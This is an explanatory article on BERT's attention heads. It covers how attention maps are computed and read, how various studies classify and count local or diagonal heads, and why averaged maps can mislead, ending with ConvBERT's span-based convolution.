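# What BERT's attention maps show about local dependencies, and how far a head can be read from its map

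## How does a BERT attention head produce the map that people draw?

BERT is a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. It turns a text into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), one for each word or word fragment, and other software uses those vectors to classify the text, find an answer in it or label its parts. Components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Each head uses a grid of numbers, which researchers can extract and draw as an attention map. Many of these maps show a bright diagonal, which means that each word takes information mostly from its neighbours. Whether the diagonal also shows that the head computes something about neighbouring words, for instance that an adjective belongs to the noun after it, depends on what the grid does inside the model and what happens to the result afterwards.

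### What BERT is and how it learns

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) built its model from the transformer, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had introduced for machine translation. BERT uses only the transformer's encoder, the half that represents a text. In a GPT-style model, which writes from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. BERT lifts this restriction with a small change, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as removing the step that blocks out later words. A BERT head can therefore attend to the next word as easily as to the previous one.

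That freedom rules out the usual training exercise, predicting the next word, because the next word is already in the model's input. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens in each training passage at random and trained BERT to recover them from the text on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a placeholder, [MASK], swapped 10% for random tokens and left the last 10% unchanged. The placeholder never appears when people later use the model on a task, and the mixture reduces that mismatch. At the same time, they trained BERT to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text, which was true half the time. The training text consisted of 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labels.

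Fine-tuning comes next and takes far less computation than pretraining. A user adds a small output layer to the pretrained model and trains both on labelled examples of one task. Many of those tasks come from GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled to test models across a range of language tasks, some with little training data. In one GLUE task, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In most of the others, it compares a pair of texts, judging for example whether two sentences paraphrase each other, whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another.

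When comparing attention maps, it matters whether the model had been fine-tuned. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues took the maps in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) from pretrained BERT running on Wikipedia paragraphs. For *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues counted patterns in copies they had fine-tuned on GLUE tasks.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It keeps common words as single tokens and breaks rarer words into pieces; it broke up about 8% of the words in the data that Clark and colleagues used for their word-level tests. The tokenizer also adds a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input and another, [SEP], at the end of each segment, so a pair of sentences contains one [CLS] and two [SEP]s. When people fine-tune BERT for classification, the new output layer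 uses the final vector at [CLS] as a summary of the whole input.

Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two sizes that Devlin and colleagues reported on. That vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its segment, and one, called the position embedding, for its place in the sequence. Without position embeddings, there would be little reason to expect diagonals in the map, because the attention calculation does not itself depend on token order. Two occurrences of "the" in the same segment would start out identical, so a head in the first layer would have to give them equal weight, even if one were next to the attending token and the other twenty words away.

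*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sketches one way a head could use position embeddings to always attend to the previous token. If the position embeddings follow sine waves of different lengths, as they did in the original transformer, moving one step along the text amounts to rotating the vector by a fixed amount. A head can learn the rotation that makes each position match best with the one before it. BERT learns its position embeddings during training, so the sketch applies to it only to the extent that the learned vectors are wave-like.

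The vectors pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that run in parallel, for a total of 144 heads. After its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward network that processes every position separately. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a hidden embedding.

### One head, one row

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions to settle how much weight each position receives. The values are the material that the head then collects. Stack the queries, keys and values of the whole input into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, with one row per token, and the head's calculation fits on one line:

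$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{result} = AV$$

Here $d$ is 64, the length of a query or key. The softmax works on one row at a time. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the row's total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Saying that one token "attends to" another means only that the head gives the second token a large weight when updating the first.

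Take the five-token input "[CLS] the dog ran [SEP]" and follow the row for "dog", with invented scores.

| Row for "dog" | [CLS] | the | dog | ran | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score (query · key) | 8 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Divided by √64 = 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 20.09 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| Attention weight | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The exponentials add up to about 33.9, and dividing each by that total gives the last line. "Dog" attends mostly to "the", the token before it, but "ran", with a score of zero, still gets 3%. The softmax never returns an exact zero and the weights in a row always sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every scaled score leaves them unchanged.

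Without the division by 8, "the" would take more than 99.9% of the row's weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because they suspected that large raw scores push the softmax to extremes where the training signal almost vanishes.

The head then multiplies each of the five value vectors by its weight and adds the results, so its output for "dog" is 0.59 times the value vector of "the", plus 0.22 times the value vector of [SEP], and so on.

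### Reading the map

Doing the same calculation for all five tokens gives five rows, which together form the map. Kovaleva and colleagues define it as an $L \times L$ array of weights for one head and one input, where $L$ is the number of tokens. Here is the map for the invented head, with the "dog" row third from the top.

| Attending token ↓ / attended token → | [CLS] | the | dog | ran | [SEP] |
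|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| the | **0.62** | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| dog | 0.08 | **0.59** | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| ran | 0.05 | 0.07 | **0.61** | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| [SEP] | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | **0.57** | 0.25 |

The main diagonal runs from the top left to the bottom right, through the cells where a token attends to itself. The large weights in bold sit one cell to the left of it, which shows that the head attends to the previous token. A line one cell to the right would show attention to the next token. Kovaleva and colleagues call both the "diagonal" pattern, one of five they distinguish, and define it by attention to the previous or following token. In a looser sense, a diagonal pattern can also include a line on the main diagonal. [CLS] has no previous token, so its weight has to go elsewhere and its row breaks the pattern.

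The map isn't symmetric. The weight from "dog" to "the" is 0.59, but the weight from "the" to "dog" is 0.06, because queries and keys come from different matrices and each row is normalised separately. It is therefore important to check the axes of any published map, since swapping rows and columns makes a previous-token head look exactly like a next-token head. Colour conventions also differ. In the figures of Kovaleva and colleagues, darker cells mean larger weights, so the diagonal they call "bright" appears dark. Clark and colleagues often replace the grid with lines between two copies of the sentence, with darker lines for larger weights.

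Some maps have words on their axes, although BERT processes word pieces. To convert attention between pieces into attention between words, Clark and colleagues summed the weights going to the pieces of a split word and averaged the weights coming from them, which keeps every row summing to 1. If a word's second piece attended strongly to its first, the word will then appear to attend to itself, so the conversion can move weight from beside the main diagonal onto it.

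The axis labels call for some caution even without any conversion. In the first layer, the row for "dog" starts from the vector for "dog" plus its segment and position. From the second layer on, the vector at that position also contains information from other tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, point out that drawings of attention "between words" therefore show attention between such mixtures. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, warn that authors often hand-pick the maps they publish and that readers shouldn't take them as definitive evidence.

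### What happens after the weights

The map records $A$ and stops there, while the head's contribution to the model takes a few more steps. The blend $AV$ has 64 numbers per position and the model's vectors have 768, so the head multiplies its blend by one more learned matrix, the output matrix, to bring it up to full size. The layer then adds together the contributions of all 12 heads. (Vaswani and colleagues describe this step as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are the same arithmetic.)

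Finally, the layer adds that sum to the vector that was at the position before. This is the residual connection. If $x_i$ is the old vector at position $i$, the new one is

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\left(x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \mathrm{head}_h(i)\right)$$

where LN, layer normalization, rescales the vector to a standard range. The heads thus amend the old vector and don't replace it. "Dog" remains largely "dog" even if no head in the layer gives it any noticeable weight.

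In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split each new vector in BERT-base into a part that came from other positions and a part that came from the position itself, then compared their lengths. By attention weights alone, the share from other positions averages 97%, since heads put little weight on the token they are updating. Including the residual connection and layer normalization lowers the average to about 19%, with a range of 1% to 61% depending on the token and the layer. The calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks. It also covers only one layer at a time, and small changes across twelve layers can add up to a large one.

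When the same researchers drew this fuller accounting as an attention-style map, it showed almost nothing but the main diagonal. That diagonal has a different origin from the one in the table above, because it comes mostly from the old vectors that the residual connection carries forward, whatever the heads attend to.

An attention map shows where a head attends on a given input, because the weights in the drawing are the weights the head used. It shows only part of what the head computes. Elhage and colleagues treat the two as separable, with the query and key matrices determining which positions information comes from, and the value and output matrices determining what information moves and how it is written to the destination. Two heads could have identical previous-token maps while one passes on which word came before and the other only whether that word was plural. The map also omits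 the size of each contribution, which depends on the length of the transformed vector as well as on the weight, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) stress in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*.

A single head may not be the right unit to study, either. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 conference paper, examines transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the correct computation is known in advance. The task constrained only the combined contribution of the heads, not how the computation is divided among them. The computation behind a diagonal map may therefore be spread over several heads whose maps look nothing like that diagonal.

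## Which patterns do BERT's heads show, and how many heads look local?

In published counts, the share of BERT's heads that look local ranges from 6% to about a quarter. Much of the difference comes from how researchers define "local". One group required a head to give more than half its weight to a single neighbouring token, while another also accepted weight spread over a stretch of nearby text.

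### Five classes of map

Kovaleva and colleagues examined attention maps from pretrained BERT and from copies fine-tuned on GLUE tasks. They found the same few patterns across many heads and sorted the maps into five classes.

| Class | What the map looks like | What the researchers thought it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Bright columns, mainly at [CLS] and [SEP] | Pretraining |
| Diagonal | A bright line beside the main diagonal | Pretraining |
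| Vertical + diagonal | Both of these at once | Pretraining |
| Block | Bright squares, as tokens attend within their own sentence of a pair | Possibly meaning and grammar |
| Heterogeneous | No fixed structure; the map changes with the input | Possibly meaning and grammar |

The classes cover every possible map, because "heterogeneous" includes any map that doesn't fit the other four. The right-hand column is interpretation, and the researchers tested only parts of it. They first suspected that some bright columns in the maps marked linguistically important words, such as nouns or negations. To check, they added up the weight each head gave to a given kind of token across the whole input and divided by the input's length. Nearly all the bright columns were at [CLS] or [SEP]. Some heads in the fine-tuned copies gave more weight to nouns, direct objects or negation words than the same heads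 in pretrained BERT, but the amounts were negligible compared with what the special tokens received.

The columns also fall on different tokens at different depths. Kovaleva and colleagues found that earlier layers attend more to [CLS] and later ones to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues found a similar order in pretrained BERT, with periods and commas gaining weight in the deepest layers. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention weight went to [SEP]. An even spread over a typical 128-token segment would have given the two [SEP] tokens together about 1/64 of it. A head that sends most of its weight to [SEP] on most inputs has little left to form a diagonal, which affects how many heads count as local.

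Clark and colleagues also describe heads, especially in the lower layers, that don't clearly fit any of the five classes. These heads spread their weight so broadly that no single word gets more than about 10%, and their output is roughly a blend of the whole sentence. Their maps would presumably count as "heterogeneous" or "block". If some count as heterogeneous, that class includes both maps that depend closely on the sentence and maps that are nearly flat.

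### From 400 labelled maps to percentages

To estimate how common each class was, Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand. They made these maps by feeding random task examples to the matching fine-tuned copies of BERT. Vertical maps made up 30% of the sample. They then trained a convolutional neural network, a type designed for recognising images, to sort maps into the five classes. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of maps assigned to a class that belong there, with recall, the share of maps belonging to a class that the network assigns to it. They don't mention holding back any labelled maps for testing, so the score on unseen maps may be lower.

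The researchers ran the network on up to 1,000 validation examples for each task, so its 144 heads produced up to 144,000 maps per task. The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% on MRPC, the paraphrase task, to 61% on QQP, the task with pairs of Quora questions.

Kovaleva and colleagues call these figures an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture meaningful structure beyond adjacency and separator tokens. The true share could be far lower, because a map can vary with the input without tracking anything a linguist would recognise. The bound also excludes block maps, which they list as possible carriers of meaning and grammar, and diagonal maps, even though neighbouring words in English are often grammatically related.

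An F1 score of 0.86 is good enough to show that the classes recur, but it is weaker evidence for the size of a small class. Suppose 7% of maps are truly diagonal, and the network labels all of them correctly but also mislabels 3% of the other maps as diagonal. The estimate would be almost 10%, and more than a quarter of the maps labeled diagonal would be mistakes.

### What fine-tuning changes

The same study compared each head's maps before and after fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues wrote out each map as one long list of weights, so that a 30-token input gives 900 numbers, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists:

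$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Here $a$ holds the weights from pretrained BERT and $b$ those from the fine-tuned copy. A value of 1 means that the two maps are identical, and lower values mean that they differ more. The measure mostly reflects changes in the largest weights, because they dominate the sums. The researchers averaged over up to 1,000 examples per task and found the largest changes in the last two layers on every task except QQP.

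Fine-tuning raised task scores by 35.9 points on average, and Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the last two layers encode the task-specific features behind the gain. The maps alone don't establish that, because fine-tuning also changes parts of the model that an attention map doesn't show. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 49.1% on the two-way film-review task, which is about chance, so almost any successful training would have produced a large gain.

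Later work supports the narrower finding that fine-tuning changes attention mostly near the top of the model. *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) scored the heads of BERT-base for several kinds of behaviour, including attention to nearby tokens, before and after fine-tuning on four GLUE tasks. The scores changed little in the first eight layers, but in the last four, attention shifted from [SEP] towards tokens in the same sentence.

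### Three counts of local heads

The strictest count comes from Clark and colleagues. They ran pretrained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments and averaged the weight each head gave to the previous, current and next token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half their weight to the previous token. Five heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, gave more than half to the next token. Together these are 9 of the model's 144 heads, or 6%. Most heads gave little weight to the current token, so a bright line on the main diagonal is uncommon in BERT.

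Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, give exact shares for all five classes. They fine-tuned their own copies of BERT-base on five GLUE tasks and classified the attention maps with Kovaleva's trained network. They focused on a modified form of attention but also reported results for ordinary attention weights.

| Task | Diagonal | Vertical + diagonal | Vertical | Block | Heterogeneous | Total |
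|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 10.2% | 14.9% | 31.8% | 3.4% | 39.8% | 100.1% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 7.4% | 15.2% | 27.9% | 4.5% | 45.1% | 100.1% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 7.4% | 15.2% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 45.1% | 100.3% |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 8.2% | 1.8% | 35.5% | 4.0% | 50.4% | 99.9% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 6.1% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 38.5% | 37.8% | 100.0% |

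Diagonal maps account for 6 to 10% and mixed maps for 0 to 15%. If both count as local, the local share is 25% on MRPC but only 6% on SST-2.

RTE and QNLI are different datasets, but their rows match to the decimal in four of the five classes. They differ only in the block column, where the QNLI value brings that row's total to 100.3%. The rows for the modified attention differ between the two tasks, as one would expect, so a copying error looks likely. The QNLI figures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

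SST-2 has a different problem because its inputs are single sentences. Kovaleva and colleagues defined the block pattern by attention within each sentence of a pair, so it has no clear meaning there. The network nevertheless labelled 38.5% of SST-2 maps as block, compared with 3 to 5% on the sentence-pair tasks. A single sentence fills the whole map, so the network may be classifying a broad spread of weight as one large square. Whatever the cause, the labels don't mean the same thing on SST-2 as on the other tasks, which makes its low shares of diagonal and mixed maps hard to interpret.

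The remaining rows don't agree closely either. The mixed share is 14.9% on MRPC and 1.8% on STS-B, although both tasks compare two sentences. The heterogeneous share on MRPC is 39.8%, while Kovaleva and colleagues reported 32% with the same classifier. Some difference is expected, because Sun and Marasović used test examples and a separately fine-tuned model, but the gap of about eight points shows how much these percentages can vary.

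Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, avoided hand labels. They took the larger version of BERT, with 24 layers of 16 heads, after fine-tuning on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. For each of its 384 heads they computed 21 numbers: the weight that tokens give to themselves, the weight on four kinds of token ([CLS], [SEP], commas and periods), and the weight in 16 distance windows. Each window covers one sixteenth of the possible distances. If $W_i$ is the set of distances in window $i$ and the input has $L$ tokens, the value for that window is

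$$F_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{s}\sum_{d \in W_i}\left(A_{s,\,s-d} + A_{s,\,s+d}\right)$$

where the two terms in brackets are the weights that position $s$ gives to the positions $d$ steps before and after it. The formula adds up the weight at a certain range of distances and averages it over all attending tokens. In a 160-token input, each window is ten tokens deep, so the nearest one reaches about ten tokens in both directions.

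Guan and colleagues averaged these numbers over 1,000 SQuAD examples. They then used k-means, which groups items with similar numbers, to divide the heads into four clusters, which they named "dense", "diagonal", "dense and vertical", and "vertical". Heads in the diagonal cluster gave high weight to the short-range windows and moderate weight to special tokens, and they appeared in almost every layer. When the researchers repeated the clustering on random halves of the data, about 95% of the assignments stayed the same. Three or five clusters were also stable, but people could not tell the patterns apart, so the choice of four rests partly on human judgement.

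The paper gives the diagonal share as 25.56%, which is almost certainly a misprint for 26.56%. The four printed shares add up to only 98.99%, and no whole number of the 384 heads gives 25.56%. The other three shares correspond exactly to 100, 131 and 51 heads, which leaves 102, or 26.56%. Either way, about a quarter of the heads are diagonal by this method.

### Why the counts differ

Whether a head counts as local depends on the rule used to define local. For example, on a 128-token sentence pair, a hypothetical head might give 30% of its weight to the previous token, 10% to the next token, 10% to tokens three to eight positions away, 40% to the two [SEP] tokens, and 10% to distant words.

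| Study | What the researchers classified | Rule for "local" | Verdict on this head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Heads, averaged over inputs | Over 50% of the weight on the previous token, or over 50% on the next | Not local |
| Sun and Marasović | Individual maps | The image classifier recognises a diagonal | Probably vertical + diagonal |
| Guan and colleagues | Heads, averaged over inputs | The head falls in the cluster with strong short-range windows | Probably diagonal |
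| Pande and colleagues | Heads, tested over many inputs | Tokens within two positions get, on average, more than three times an even share | Local, and also a special-token head |

Clark's rule requires one dominant neighbour. Guan's method sums the weight over the nearest eight tokens on each side, where this head puts half its total, and the diagonal cluster allows for a fair amount of weight on special tokens. Unsurprisingly, this looser method finds about four times the share of local heads.

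Sun and Marasović's percentages also count individual maps, not heads. Because a head may show a clean diagonal on some inputs and a bright column on others, these percentages can't be converted directly into numbers of heads. Clark and Guan, by contrast, assign each head a single average. The models differ too, and BERT-large may contain a larger proportion of local heads than BERT-base. None of these studies applied one rule to both sizes, so the published figures can't separate the effect of size from that of method.

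Fine-tuning is a less likely explanation, because all nine of Clark's local heads are in the first eight layers and fine-tuning mostly changes the layers above. Guan and colleagues found a similar mix of head types in pretrained and fine-tuned BERT-large, and the differences were mainly in the highest layers.

Pande and colleagues set out to fix the lack of a common yardstick. For each role a head might play, they listed the tokens it ought to attend to. For a local head, these are the token itself and the two on either side. If a head gives these $m$ tokens a combined weight $w$ in an input of $L$ tokens, its score is

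$$\beta = \frac{w/m}{1/L} = \frac{wL}{m}$$

A head that spreads its weight evenly scores 1. The invented head gives 40% of its weight to the five local tokens, so it scores $0.4 \times 128/5 \approx 10$, well above the researchers' threshold of 3. They also required a statistical test over 1,000 inputs to support the claim that the mean score exceeds the threshold, because scores varied widely between inputs and a few extreme inputs could lift a simple average above 3.

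The score makes different roles comparable, but its threshold is easier to reach on longer inputs. To score 3, a head needs 37.5% of its weight on the five local tokens when the input has 40 tokens, about 12% at 128 tokens, and just under 3% at 512. A head can also qualify for several roles at once, and many did. On average, 73% of heads qualified as special-token heads, and these overlapped heavily with the local ones. Assigning each head to exactly one class hides some of this overlap.

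### Counts in newer models

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) asked a language model to write short Python programs that predict a head's map from the text alone. They scored each program by adding up the smaller of the predicted and real weights in every cell, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. The best programs averaged 69% on GPT-2, 74% on TinyLlama and 79% on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The programs fitted BERT-base heads less well, which the researchers attribute to BERT's ability to attend in both directions. Part of the gap may also arise because many GPT-2 heads attend mainly to the first token, which makes them easy to imitate. One program predicted a diagonal for a BERT head that has none, so automated labels need checking against the maps.

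In some newer encoders, part of the locality comes from the design. One is ModernBERT-large, which underlies the system for choosing among options in *Deneb-Vritra* (2026). The paper explains that only every third layer can attend to the whole input, and heads in the other layers can attend to at most 64 tokens on each side. With 28 layers of 16 heads, that restricts 288 of 448 heads. A 64-token reach is still much wider than a diagonal line, so the restriction alone doesn't make a head attend to immediately neighbouring tokens. But it would complicate any comparison with BERT on long inputs.

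Most of the recent counts are of decoder models, which write from left to right and therefore can't have next-token heads. The most detailed count is in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026). Oskin examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages from novels and sorted each head's attention weight by the kind of token that received it, such as the previous token, a band 17 to 64 tokens back, or an earlier occurrence of the same word. He left out "sinks", tokens such as the start marker that receive weight when a head has nothing to retrieve, which accounted for 60% of all the weight.

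In Mistral, the previous token was the leading destination for 214 heads, or 21%. Clark found only four previous-token heads in 144, but used a much stricter test, which required the previous token to take more than half of a head's attention. In Mistral's median head, the leading destination held only 23% of the non-sink weight, and only one head in the model came close to serving a single destination. When Oskin merged everything within 64 tokens into one local category, 191 heads, or 19%, became almost purely local. He observes that the clean specialists of earlier head-labelling studies, including Clark's, appear in Mistral only after such merging. The comparison is loose because the models, texts and rules differ.

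In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that give, on average, at least 10% of their weight to the token a fixed number of steps back. They found such heads, at distances of zero to four tokens, in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Clark's threshold is five times as high, but 10% on one position is still a strong preference in the 6,000-token inputs that Cheng and colleagues used.

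Sometimes the definition fixes the number of local heads in advance. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) ranks heads by how far back they attend on average and labels the lowest group local, for example the bottom 30%. The cutoff sets that share, so it isn't a finding, but the maps still show a sawtooth along the diagonal, with attention staying close inside a phrase and reaching further back when a new phrase begins. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) measures how well heads in two Qwen3 models retrieve distant tokens. Only a minority retrieve them strongly, nearly all in the later half of the layers, and the paper describes the rest as relying mainly on nearby context or sinks. One of those remaining heads could send nearly all its weight to a sink and show no diagonal.

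Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, dropped the assumption that a head has one pattern. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, on Java files cut to 256 tokens. They trained an image model to compress each map into a short list of numbers, then clustered about 110,000 maps separately for every head. The recurring shapes included a diagonal over the few preceding tokens, sometimes with vertical lines in the same map. In the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, most heads' maps fell into only a few clusters, but in the 7-billion-parameter model many heads' maps varied widely, particularly in the later layers. The same head could therefore look local on one piece of code and different on the next.

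## What does averaging attention maps show, and what does it hide?

Researchers often average several attention maps before drawing them. In *ConvBERT*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2020) drew BERT's average attention map for a random sentence from MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The map had a clear diagonal. Citing Kovaleva and colleagues and Brunner and colleagues, they concluded that "a large proportion of attention heads learn local dependency". On that basis, they built a model that replaces some of BERT's heads with an operation that needs less computation and covers only nearby tokens. But an average map is not a reliable way to count heads.

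### Averaging over heads

Suppose a layer has 12 heads and the input has 20 tokens, including one [SEP]. One head gives 0.9 of its weight to the previous token, another gives 0.9 to the next token, and the remaining ten give 0.6 to [SEP]. Each head spreads the rest of its weight evenly over the other 19 tokens. A token in the middle of the sentence then has these weights:

| | Previous token | Next token | [SEP] | Each of the other 17 tokens |
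|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head (1) | 0.900 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Next-token head (1) | 0.005 | 0.900 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| [SEP] heads (10) | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.600 | 0.021 |
| **Average of all 12** | **0.093** | **0.093** | **0.501** | **0.018** |

The averaged map has a bright [SEP] column and a band on each side of the main diagonal. The bands are five times as bright as the background, although only two of the 12 heads produce them.

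Now suppose that all 12 heads had the same map, the one in the bottom row of the table. The average would be the same. By Clark's rule, which requires more than half the weight on one neighbour, this layer has no local heads, while the layer with two specialists has two. A looser rule might count all 12 identical heads as local. The average alone therefore can't show how many heads are local. It does correctly show that half of the layer's total attention goes to [SEP] and 19% to the adjacent tokens.

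The two layers also differ in what they can compute. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, write a layer's output in a form that makes this easy to see. Leaving out constant terms, token $j$ contributes the following to position $i$:

$$x_j \sum_{h} A^{(h)}_{ij} W^{(h)}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W^{(h)}$ combines the value and output matrices of head $h$. If all heads have the same map, the weight $A_{ij}$ factors out of the sum over heads, and every token goes through the same combined matrix. The layer then treats the previous and next tokens alike, so its attention output stays the same if their vectors are swapped. With two specialists, the previous token goes mainly through one matrix and the next token mainly through another. The averaged map loses this difference because it doesn't show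 which weights go with which matrix.

Comparing the average entropy of the individual heads with the entropy of their averaged map can show whether averaging hides differences between them. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight. Over 20 tokens, it ranges from 0 bits, when all the weight is on one token, to 4.3 bits, when the weight is spread evenly. In the layer with two specialists, the entropies of the individual heads average 2.4 bits, but the averaged row has an entropy of 2.9 bits. If the heads were identical, both numbers would be 2.9. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports both measures for an image model trained with a new objective. Its heads concentrated their attention more than those of the original DINOv2 model, but their average still covered a broad range of image regions, so a diffuse average can come from sharply focused heads.

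Removing special tokens also changes how strong the diagonals look, by an amount that depends on whether the rescaling comes before or after averaging. Rogers and colleagues point out that many studies look only at attention between words, which they consider unjustified if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs. In the worked example, deleting the [SEP] column from the average and rescaling the row doubles each band from 0.093 to 0.186. Rescaling each head before averaging raises each band only to 0.120, because the ten [SEP] heads then spread their full weight over the other tokens.

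### Averaging over inputs and along the diagonal

Averaging each head's map over many inputs still gives a separate map for each head. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) did this for the first and tenth layers of DeiT, a transformer that treats image patches as tokens, using 100 images. Before training, the maps looked random. After training, most first-layer heads focused on the attending patch and its immediate surroundings, while heads in the tenth layer attended to patches much further away. Because the figure shows each head separately, it can support a statement about "most heads", which ConvBERT's figure can't.

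However, averaging over inputs favours positional patterns. In every sentence, the cell just left of the main diagonal represents attention to the previous token, so this attention adds up across inputs. Attention to a verb or a repeated name falls in different cells in different sentences, so averaging blurs it. In BERT, even attention to [SEP] spreads over several columns when sentences differ in length, while [CLS] stays in the first column. Cordonnier and colleagues averaged over 100 test images to remove the dependence on image content. In the averaged maps, some heads appeared to attend at a fixed distance from the query pixel. Others relied more on content, which is easier to see in the single-image maps in the paper's appendix.

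An average over inputs also hides how consistent a head is. A head that gives the previous token an attention weight of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest has the same mean as one that always gives it 0.45. Pande and colleagues show a BERT head that passed their threshold on average score but failed their statistical test.

A third method averages along a diagonal, which gives one number per head for each distance. Cheng and colleagues call it the average slash score. For a distance of $\Delta$ tokens back, they define it as

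$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N} A_{i,\,i-\Delta}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. They estimated it from 500 prompts and left out entries involving the first four positions, which attract unusually large weights. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) had already used the mean weight on the previous token as a head's "confidence". In a model whose heads could learn how sparse to make their attention, it found four previous-token heads with a median confidence of 95.9%.

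This score is well suited to finding positional heads because it is comparable across inputs of different lengths. But it doesn't show whether the line is unbroken. A head that gives 0.5 to the previous token in every row scores 0.5, and so does a head that gives it all of its attention in half the rows and none in the others. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ at the chosen distance in at least a share $1-\eta$ of the rows. With both tolerances at 0.1, neither head would qualify, but counting the rows that meet the weight threshold would distinguish them, since none do in the first head and half do in the second.

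### How ConvBERT models nearby words

ConvBERT's replacement is a form of convolution, an operation that computes each output as a weighted sum over a small window of neighbours. With a window of $k$ tokens and weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the output at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LConv}(V, w, i) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, V_{i+j-\lceil (k+1)/2 \rceil}$$

where $V$ holds one value vector per token. For $k=9$, the window runs from four tokens before position $i$ to four tokens after it.

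A conventional convolution learns its weights during training and then applies them at every position. An earlier variant, dynamic convolution, computes new weights at each position from the vector of the current token. Jiang and colleagues object that it would give "can" the same weights as a noun and as a verb. Strictly, that is true only of vectors without any context, and BERT's vectors contain context from the second layer on. Their own version, span-based dynamic convolution, looks at the surrounding words directly:

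1. A small convolution summarises the tokens around position $i$ in a key vector, $k^s_i$.
2. The model multiplies this key by the query $q_i$, number by number.
3. A learned matrix $W_f$ turns the product into $k$ scores, and a softmax turns the scores into weights.
4. The model uses the weights to add up the value vectors in the window.

In one formula, with $\odot$ for multiplication number by number:

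$$\mathrm{SDConv}(i) = \mathrm{LConv}\big(V,\ \mathrm{softmax}(W_f(q_i \odot k^s_i)),\ i\big)$$

The result resembles an attention row that can only reach nine tokens. Its weights are positive, sum to 1 and change with the text. For each query, an attention head instead scores every token in the input by comparing the query with that token's own key. The computation it needs therefore grows with the square of the input's length, while the computation for the convolution grows in proportion to the length.

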